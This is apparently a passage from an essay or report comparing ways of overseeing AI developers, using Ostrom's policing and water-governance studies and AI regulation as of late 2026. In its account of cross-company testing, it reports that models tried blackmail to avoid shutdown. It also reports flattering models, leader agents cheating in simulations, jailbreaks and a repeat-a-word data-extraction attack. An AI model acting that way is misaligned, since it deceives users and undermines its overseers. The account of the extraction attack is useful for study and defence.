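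Some employees quit and then speak publicly. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules in September after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears that AI would escape human control. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic that month with a similar warning, was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October alongside representatives of the big AI companies. The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the city considered new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A resignation can get a lot of attention, but it also leaves one fewer person monitoring the company from inside.

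### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Rival developers have the skill to test a model properly, and unlike employees they don't depend on its maker for a salary. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual filters switched off, and published their results that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It reported that o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looked worse because they were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down, though only in scenarios that the testers had designed to encourage blackmail.

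OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when two sets conflicted. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. On questions likely to make a model invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models refused far less often but got more answers wrong.

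Both companies published findings favorable to the other, which makes the exercise more believable. It was still quite shallow. Neither company saw the other's training records or unreleased models, so neither could have found anything like the message board at OpenAI. Each also knew its own models better, and some tests were a poor fit for the other company's models. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the testing but before publication, so the results were partly out of date by the time they appeared.

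The two companies also did this by agreement. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. A rival that depends on such a promise is much like an invited evaluator, except that it also competes for the same customers.

### Why rivals watch, and why they keep quiet

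Companies watch each other closely when they have something to lose. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. Nobody had to pay Anthropic to look for this because it had its own interests to protect, like a downstream farmer who notices that the water has stopped.

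Anthropic has less reason to look for a safety test that a rival skipped. It might still publicise one to win customers, but the rival could retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposing a rival's fault brings in business worth 5, but every developer loses 3 because public trust falls. If the rival then exposes a fault in return, it takes back the 5 and every developer loses another 3. The first company ends up 6 worse off than if it had said nothing. Two companies that both understand this can keep quiet about each other's faults without an explicit agreement.

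Rival companies may also prefer to tell each other about problems privately. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which members share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. This probably helps them fix problems faster, but the public can't see what they share, just as people living near a nuclear plant can't read the industry's own reviews of it.

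Competition law also leaves rivals almost no power to penalise each other. If they agreed to boycott an unsafe developer, a smaller company might reasonably suspect that the large ones were using safety as an excuse to get rid of it.

A regulator could decide which rival company tests which model, so that no developer can pick a friendly tester, and publish all the results together, so that no company looks like the aggressor. Random assignment similarly kept industrial plants in Gujarat from choosing their own pollution auditors. The regulator would also have to protect each company's trade secrets, which would probably limit rivals to testing models from outside. They could then help test finished products but would find out little about what happens during training.

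### Faults that users noticed first

In September 2020 people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic previews of tall photographs often showed a white face and cut out a Black one. Thousands of them began posting test pictures to see which face would appear. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Hong Shen and colleagues (2021) use cases like this to argue that ordinary users can find harmful behaviour that experts miss, even without knowing how the system works. Users see the system in situations the experts didn't think of, and they know from experience when something is insulting.

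Twitter had tested the cropping system for bias before launch and found none. When it tested again, it found a gap of 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people, and 8 points in favour of women over men. In May 2021 it stopped cropping ordinary photographs automatically on its phone apps. The users were right that there was a problem, although the bias was smaller than the most widely shared pictures suggested. Because people post striking examples rather than ordinary ones, users are good at discovering a fault, but someone else has to measure it.

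Better tools can help users find faults in AI systems. Michelle Lam and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, gave 17 people without technical training a system that learned from a few of their judgements and then showed them where a well-known filter for toxic comments was likely to disagree with them. The participants found problems that expert audits had already reported, and some that had received little attention. For example, the filter missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. The study was small, and finding faults gave the participants no power to change the filter.

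Chatbot users got a much faster response in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, users complained loudly, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its own tests had looked fine, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI later explained that it had put more weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people tend to reward a model that agrees with them. Users can therefore be good at monitoring behaviour that annoys them but poor at catching problems with behaviour they enjoy.

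Users in all these cases could see the fault on their own screens. But they can't see an unreleased model, and they may not recognise a harm that reaches them, as with the job applicants in New York who couldn't tell whether software had rejected them. Many of the people AI might hurt most don't use the product. User audits are therefore far better suited to bias, flattery and bad advice than to a biological weapon or an escaped agent.

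### Getting somebody to fix it

A user who finds a serious flaw in an AI model has to know where to report it, and shouldn't have to worry about a lawsuit. Security researchers solved much of this problem for ordinary software years ago. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws and company programmes that accept many kinds of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

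In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed what outsiders can find. When they told ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever, it eventually began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers usually do. OpenAI then blocked the prompt, but the researchers warned that this doesn't remove the memorised text from the model.

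A trial in August 2024 gave outsiders a clearer way to correct a developer's public claims about its model. *To Err is AI*, by Sean McGregor and colleagues, describes how 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel that included the model's own safety staff judged the reports, paid hackers whose findings showed that the model's public documentation needed to change, and decided what the changes should be. The institute still had the final word. It is also a non-profit that publishes nearly everything, and a more secretive company might be less cooperative.

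Reports carry more weight when the recipient can punish the developer. Alongside its whistleblower tool, the AI Office now has a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use to report a suspected breach of the AI Act, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains. The Office can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The patients in Uganda's later clinic trial didn't have that kind of backing. The complaint tool only helps with things the Act forbids, though, and a complainant still needs enough evidence to get an official to investigate.

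### How Wikipedia's editors police AI text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors are the closest equivalent in AI to Ostrom's irrigators, because they write the rules, watch one another and impose the penalties themselves. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Creston Brooks and colleagues (2024) ran detection software on new articles and flagged more than 5 per cent of the English ones created in August 2024. They had set the software to flag only 1 per cent of articles written before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps 4 per cent of the new English articles contained a lot of AI text.

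The editors had already formed a clean-up group in December 2023, but they struggled with the time monitoring took. A chatbot can produce an article in seconds, with references to books that don't exist, and a volunteer may need an hour to check them. Deleting an article normally takes a week of public discussion, which widens the gap between the time needed to create an article and the time needed to remove it.

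In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator immediately delete a page if it shows obvious signs that nobody properly reviewed its AI text, such as a sentence in which the chatbot addresses the person who asked for the article, or references that can't be real. Like the Japanese villages' opening day, the rule relies on signs that anyone can check quickly, so administrators don't have to guess whether a passage sounds artificial. Someone who removes the obvious signs can still get past the rule. In March 2026, the editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and light copy-editing.

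Most of Ostrom's other conditions are present. Every change to an article stays on public record with the account that made it. An editor who keeps adding AI text gets increasingly stern warnings and may then lose the right to edit. Administrators answer to other editors, much as guards in Ostrom's studies answered to farmers who could dismiss them for laziness. Editors choose administrators from among themselves, and since late 2024 a petition signed by 25 experienced editors within a month can force an administrator to seek the community's approval again.

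The editors have also restrained the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. In June 2025 the Foundation planned to test AI-written summaries at the top of some articles, but it paused the trial almost immediately after editors objected fiercely. It had little choice because it depends on their unpaid work.

Community monitoring works on Wikipedia because the editors control what they are protecting. They can delete a bad article, but they can't make OpenAI train a model that invents fewer references. They also rely on the Wikimedia Foundation to pay for servers and lawyers. Patients or teachers who wanted to monitor a chatbot would start without this control or support. They would need the developer to keep records they could inspect, someone to pay for their time, and a regulator required to answer their complaints. Until then, their main sanction would be to stop using the chatbot,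 which would not help people it harms who have never used it.

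## Do several overlapping overseers work better than one?

Staff, users, rival companies and invited evaluators each see a different part of what an AI developer does, and regulators have powers the others lack. Several overseers might therefore make up for one another's weaknesses, but they might also duplicate work, leave gaps, or blame one another when something goes wrong. Elinor Ostrom studied a similar trade-off in American police forces, years before she wrote about shared canals and pastures.

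### What the police studies found

In 1967 and 1973, national commissions called for small police forces to merge into larger ones. Some reformers wanted to cut the number of forces in metropolitan areas by up to 90 per cent. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker point out in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (1976) that none of the major proposals cited any evidence.

Ostrom's team compared neighbourhoods with similar housing, incomes and residents but police forces of different sizes. They surveyed residents because police departments record crime differently and may change their records when they are judged on them.

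*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) compares three small independent cities in the Indianapolis area, each with 18 to 25 officers, with three matching neighbourhoods just across the boundary, policed by a city force of more than 1,100. It reports that the large force did no better on any measure. People it served were victims of crime more often, got help less often and waited longer for it. But the small cities spent $12.76 per resident, compared with an estimated $10.72 in the city neighbourhoods, so the study didn't show that small forces were more efficient.

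The Chicago study is more striking. Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, compared two poor, black villages with three similar neighbourhoods inside Chicago. The city had more than 12,500 officers and trained its recruits for 31 weeks. The villages paid part-time officers $1.60 an hour, and one lieutenant patrolled in his own car with a radio he had bought himself. Yet 46 per cent of villagers thought their police treated everyone equally, compared with 18 per cent of the Chicago residents. Crime itself hardly differed, since about three-quarters of people in both groups had avoided it that year. Chicago spent about 14 times as much on each neighbourhood as a village spent on its whole force. (The 1977 summary calls this a gap per person, but the original figures are totals for each area.)

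The villages saved money partly at other people's expense. One village was a well-known speed trap, and until recently traffic fines had paid for most of its police. Both relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, and both lost their best officers to better-paid forces nearby.

In 1972, the team compared 44 neighbourhoods in St. Louis. The table gives the share of neighbourhoods that did better than average on each measure.

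| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| Many residents had received help | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Many said police came very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| Many rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Few knew somebody the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Neighbourhoods with the smallest forces had the least crime, but the middle-sized forces were best at helping people and responding quickly. The large forces did best only on the mistreatment measure. The percentages exaggerate some differences because the first column covers only nine neighbourhoods and the last only eleven. Residents may also think well of a small force because they know its officers, and families who worry about crime may choose to live in a suburb that has one.

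The team's wider survey of 80 metropolitan areas helps to explain the results. Forces with 10 officers or fewer assigned nearly all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 per cent. At 10 p.m., a typical force of 5 to 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of them on the street, compared with an eighth for a typical large force. At those rates, twenty forces of 10 officers would together have 40 to 50 officers on the street, while one force of 200 would have about 25.

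Small forces could do this because other bodies supplied the expensive services. Only 8 per cent of forces ran their own crime laboratory, and 15 per cent trained their own recruits. State agencies, sheriffs and regional academies did much of this work for the others. These agencies and the local police rarely duplicated each other's work. In some towns, the local police patrolled from morning until midnight and the sheriff took over for the night. State police usually kept to the main highways.

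This is good evidence for matching each task to the size of organisation that does it best. It is weaker evidence for overlap, because two forces seldom did the same job on the same street at the same time. It also hasn't led to a reliable method of reform. *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system* (Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili, 2016) reports that later research found community policing programmes mostly ineffective and often hard to sustain. It attributes this to how federal, state and local police forces responded to one another's incentives, rather than to Ostrom's findings.

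### When a second overseer helps

Supporters of polycentric governance expect that overlapping bodies can correct one another's mistakes, and that people can compare results and turn elsewhere if they get poor service. Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, sets out these claims but says that researchers have not fully confirmed the theory behind them. He reviewed 36 papers and found little on how such arrangements change the behaviour of the officials who work in them. Baldwin and colleagues later found that researchers also know too little about how the arrangements change over time.

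If two evaluators each notice 70 per cent of an AI company's safety problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 91 per cent. But if a fifth of the problems appear only in records that the company shows to nobody, the benefit is smaller. Each evaluator could still find 70 per cent by catching seven-eighths of the rest, but the two together would catch only 79 per cent, and a third would raise this to just under 80. One evaluator with access to the hidden records might find more than all three.

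A second overseer can even make things worse if each relies on the other. If both evaluators relax and each notices only 40 per cent of problems, together they catch 64 per cent, less than one diligent evaluator would have caught alone. Organisations can therefore face the same second-order free-rider problem as farmers.

Giving several bodies the power to stop a release also produces more false alarms. If three regulators each independently block 5 per cent of safe models by mistake, and any one of them can stop a release, about 14 per cent of safe models will be blocked. Preventing a disaster may justify the harm done by these extra errors.

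Companies may also look for the most lenient overseer. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Countrywide had made many of its bad loans before the move, so the new supervisor didn't cause the whole problem, but its willingness to accept such a client was a warning sign. AI companies that want to sell in Europe can't avoid European law this way, but they can choose which evaluators to invite.

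In *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel argue that some of these problems come from polycentric systems themselves. Groups with more money and skill can make better use of many separate authorities, which increases existing inequality. Small adjustments are easier to agree on than large reforms, and the system may become too complicated for outsiders to follow. All of this could easily happen with AI, where someone harmed by a product may not know which of six regulators to call, while the company that made it has a hundred lawyers to deal with them.

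### Watching the water in New York and Flint

Some of the closest studies of governments monitoring one another are about drinking water. New York City takes much of its water, unfiltered, from rural land far to the north. Under an agreement with the communities there, the city helps pay for local development and the communities accept limits that keep the water clean. Either side could cheat, the city by stopping its payments or a town by spending the money badly.

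Hanlon, Olivier and Schlager (2019), in *Suspicious Collaborators*, found that state and federal bodies do most of the water-quality monitoring under this agreement and hold the city to account. Regional bodies hold the rural communities to account for how they run the development programmes. Who monitors therefore depends on the task and on who might be tempted to cheat, as it did with the police. *Complementary safeguards for robust regional watershed governance* (2017) adds that the parties can rely on courts and public pressure, and that these safeguards work together with state and federal rules.

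Other cities have made different choices. Olivier (2021) compared the water supply agreements for Boston, New York, Portland and San Francisco and found that the risk of costly disputes might influence how they handle monitoring and penalties, but less clearly than he had expected. All of this research describes how officials designed the safeguards, so we can't use it to estimate how much dirtier the water would have been with a single monitor.

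Flint, Michigan, had several overseers too. In 2014, under a manager appointed by the state, the city began taking water from the Flint River without adding the chemicals that stop lead pipes from corroding. The state regulator had told the city it didn't need them yet. An expert at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of the problem in 2015, but his agency was unsure how far it could overrule the state and didn't issue an emergency order until January 2016. By then a local doctor and a team of university researchers had shown that lead was reaching people's homes and children's blood, and the city had gone back to its old supply.

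The Flint water crisis offers evidence both for and against overlap. Three levels of government shared responsibility, and each could blame another. But after officials had dismissed residents' complaints, people outside government found lead in the water. That would have been impossible if only the state regulator could test it.

### Why a large group can't easily discipline its leader

People often set up a shared overseer to save money. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses a simple model to show how this can weaken accountability. In the model, people join a group and share its running costs, and one of them leads it. The leader can cheat members for private gain, and members who notice may leave.

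The leader pays a share of the costs too, so losing a member makes the leader's own bill go up. In a small group it goes up a lot. In a large one it barely changes, and the threat to leave no longer frightens the leader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues find that the threat keeps the leader honest only if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *α* × *κ* × *δ*ᴸ / (*d* × (1 − *δ*ᴸ)).

The symbols mean the following:

- *m* is the number of people in the group, including the leader;
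- *κ* is the cost of running the group for one round, however many members it has;
- *d* is what the leader gains each round by cheating one member;
- *L* is the number of rounds before members may leave;
- *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, so *δ*ᴸ is the chance that it lasts until members can leave;
- *α* is the chance that a cheated member notices and goes.

The condition compares the leader's gain now with the possible loss later. Each member pays *κ*/*m*. If one leaves, everyone else pays *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round. The leader faces that increase only if the game lasts long enough and the member notices, so the expected loss is that increase multiplied by *α* × *δ*ᴸ. The gain from cheating, on the same scale, is *d* × (1 − *δ*ᴸ). Requiring the loss to be at least as large as the gain and rearranging gives the formula.

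In an invented example, the group costs 100 to run, the leader gains 10 by cheating a member, *δ*ᴸ is 0.8, and a cheated member has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and leaving. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 100 × 0.8 / (10 × 0.2), or 20. Since 5 × 4 is 20, the largest group with an honest leader has five people. At that size, one departure would raise the leader's share of the cost from 20 to 25. If the chance of noticing and leaving falls to 15 per cent, the right-hand side is 6 and the limit is three people.

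The members are still tempted to join a bigger group. In a group of 20, each would pay only 5 instead of 20, but the leader could safely cheat them. If 30 people want both shared costs and honest leaders, they need at least six groups in the first example and ten in the second. This is a reason to have several centres even when one large centre would be cheaper.

The same reasoning applies to a world AI agency with 100 member governments. If its running cost were the same, each government would pay 1, and if one left, the others would each pay about 1.01. One departure would therefore put little pressure on an agency that had grown lazy or too friendly with the companies. The comparison is limited because a large government might pay far more than an equal share, and several governments might leave together. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also say that audits, courts and a leader's reputation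 could keep larger groups honest.

An AI company with many evaluators is in a similar position to the leader. If its only evaluator resigned in protest, the company would be embarrassed, but if one of five did, it could say that four remain. Adding evaluators makes it more likely that somebody will publish a problem, but it also makes losing any one of them matter less to the company.

### What happened when AI agents played the game

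Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations of the game, each played by 30 copies of a small language model, GPT-6 Luna. Five simulations began with every agent in one group, and five began with every agent independent. Each lasted 20 periods, and agents could change groups between periods. With the numbers they used, joining was worthwhile in groups of at least three, and leaders had reason to be honest in groups of up to seven.

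At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but they didn't last. Groups grew, sometimes to 14 members. Their leaders cheated, members left, and new groups formed. After the first period, leaders cheated members 53 per cent of the time in simulations that began with one big group, and 42 per cent in the others. Leaders also kept nearly all the savings from sharing costs. Where everyone began in one group, ordinary members ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed alone.

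In these simulations, a cheated member always noticed and had to leave, but the leaders kept cheating, partly because they could find replacements. The formula assumes that a lost member never comes back, whereas here members could return and others could join. The researchers also showed the leaders' decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. In the same situations, Sol started cheating someone new 42 per cent of the time and Luna 32 per cent. When Sol cheated and Luna didn't, Sol mostly wrote that new members would soon arrive, while Luna mostly wrote that its costs would rise.

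The experiment had only five pairs of simulations, and the decisions within each one influenced one another. The models' explanations may not be the real reasons for their choices. The experiment is also weak evidence about people, who can be ashamed, take revenge or organise a walkout. Its most useful lesson for oversight is that having many centres does not make any of them honest, and that leaving is a weak punishment when others are waiting to join. A company that can easily find another evaluator has less reason to fear losing the one it has.

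### Who oversees AI in December 2026?

The newest arrangement in the United States began at the White House on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", "Super Intelligence" being President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

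The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will later turn the promises into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

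The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may start work before the companies have settled the standards. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as they do under the Illinois law.

Congress is considering stronger oversight. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion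 draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants more than METR's staff at Anthropic, because the government would employ them and the company couldn't remove them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

| Overseer | Source of its power | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
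| Evaluators inside companies | Agreements with the companies | See internal models and records, and publish some findings | The company controls access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly agreements with developers | Test models and publish results | It can't block a release |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act | Demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | It covers models offered in the EU |
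| California | SB 53 | Require safety plans and incident reports, and seek penalties | It doesn't require an outside audit |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Require a yearly outside audit | The developer hires the auditor |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A voluntary promise | Check a company's internal controls | The company faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise |
| The proposed federal regulator | Bills in Congress | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones | It doesn't exist yet |

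### Do these bodies take account of one another?

Many separate overseers form a polycentric system only if they adjust to one another. American lawmakers have begun to coordinate their AI rules in this way. California's SB 53 lets the state accept a federal incident report instead of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. New York's governor had the state's RAISE Act rewritten to follow California's law more closely, so that companies wouldn't face two very different sets of demands. All three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

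But reporting deadlines still differ, which would matter in an emergency. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A company might have to report one incident to three authorities by three different deadlines. This is mostly a nuisance for a large developer, and it is better than having no reports. It would be worse if each authority assumed that another was investigating.

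Sharing evidence is a bigger problem. A regulator without its own right to see the data that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report can't build on METR's work, so it has to start again or trust a summary. In the metropolitan police system, by contrast, a village officer could send evidence to a state laboratory and use the result.

The private evaluators also provide fewer independent checks than their number suggests. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare them, but any weakness in its methods could affect its findings at both companies. Similarly, a developer that used one firm for both its Illinois audit and its White House audit would save money, but it would get no second opinion, and a weakness in the firm's methods could affect both audits.

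For now, the overseers mostly work separately. They read one another's public reports and borrow from one another's laws, but none has to act when another finds something alarming.

### One AI regulator or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of international institutions to compare a single world body for AI with many smaller ones. A central body would have more political power. It could stop countries and companies from taking each question to whichever forum suited them best. It would also save effort, which matters most to poor countries that can't send experts to many separate meetings.

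A central body, however, may take years to set up and be slow to change. If it fails or the industry captures it, no other body is there to take over. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak rules that many will. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse.

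Later writers have looked for something in between. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify each country's regulation of AI, leaving national regulators to deal with the companies. Countries could then refuse to trade in certain AI products with those that failed certification. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that a new central body was unlikely to work while the great powers distrusted one another, and that governments should strengthen the institutions they already have. They may be right about the politics, but existing institutions will help little if none can inspect the companies that build most frontier models.

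AI companies may replace a model within months. One large agency that takes years to change its rules could be too slow to oversee them, and so could a system in which six bodies must agree before anyone acts. Several bodies can look for problems at once and disagree in public, but at least one of them needs the legal power to stop a dangerous release without waiting for the others.

The police studies suggest how to divide the rest of the work. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rare experts, secret information and secure computers, so it resembles a crime laboratory. One or two well-funded public institutes could do it for everyone. Watching training runs and talking to staff is more like patrol, because it depends on people who know the place and are there often, so each company would need its own team. Complaints from users should go to a nearby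 office that has to reply.

This division of labour would work only if the overseers shared information. An evaluator who saw agents leaving one another messages would need to know which institute could interpret the messages and which regulator could order the company to stop. The regulator would also need a duty to decide quickly. In Flint, an EPA expert recognised the danger months before the agency used its power to act.
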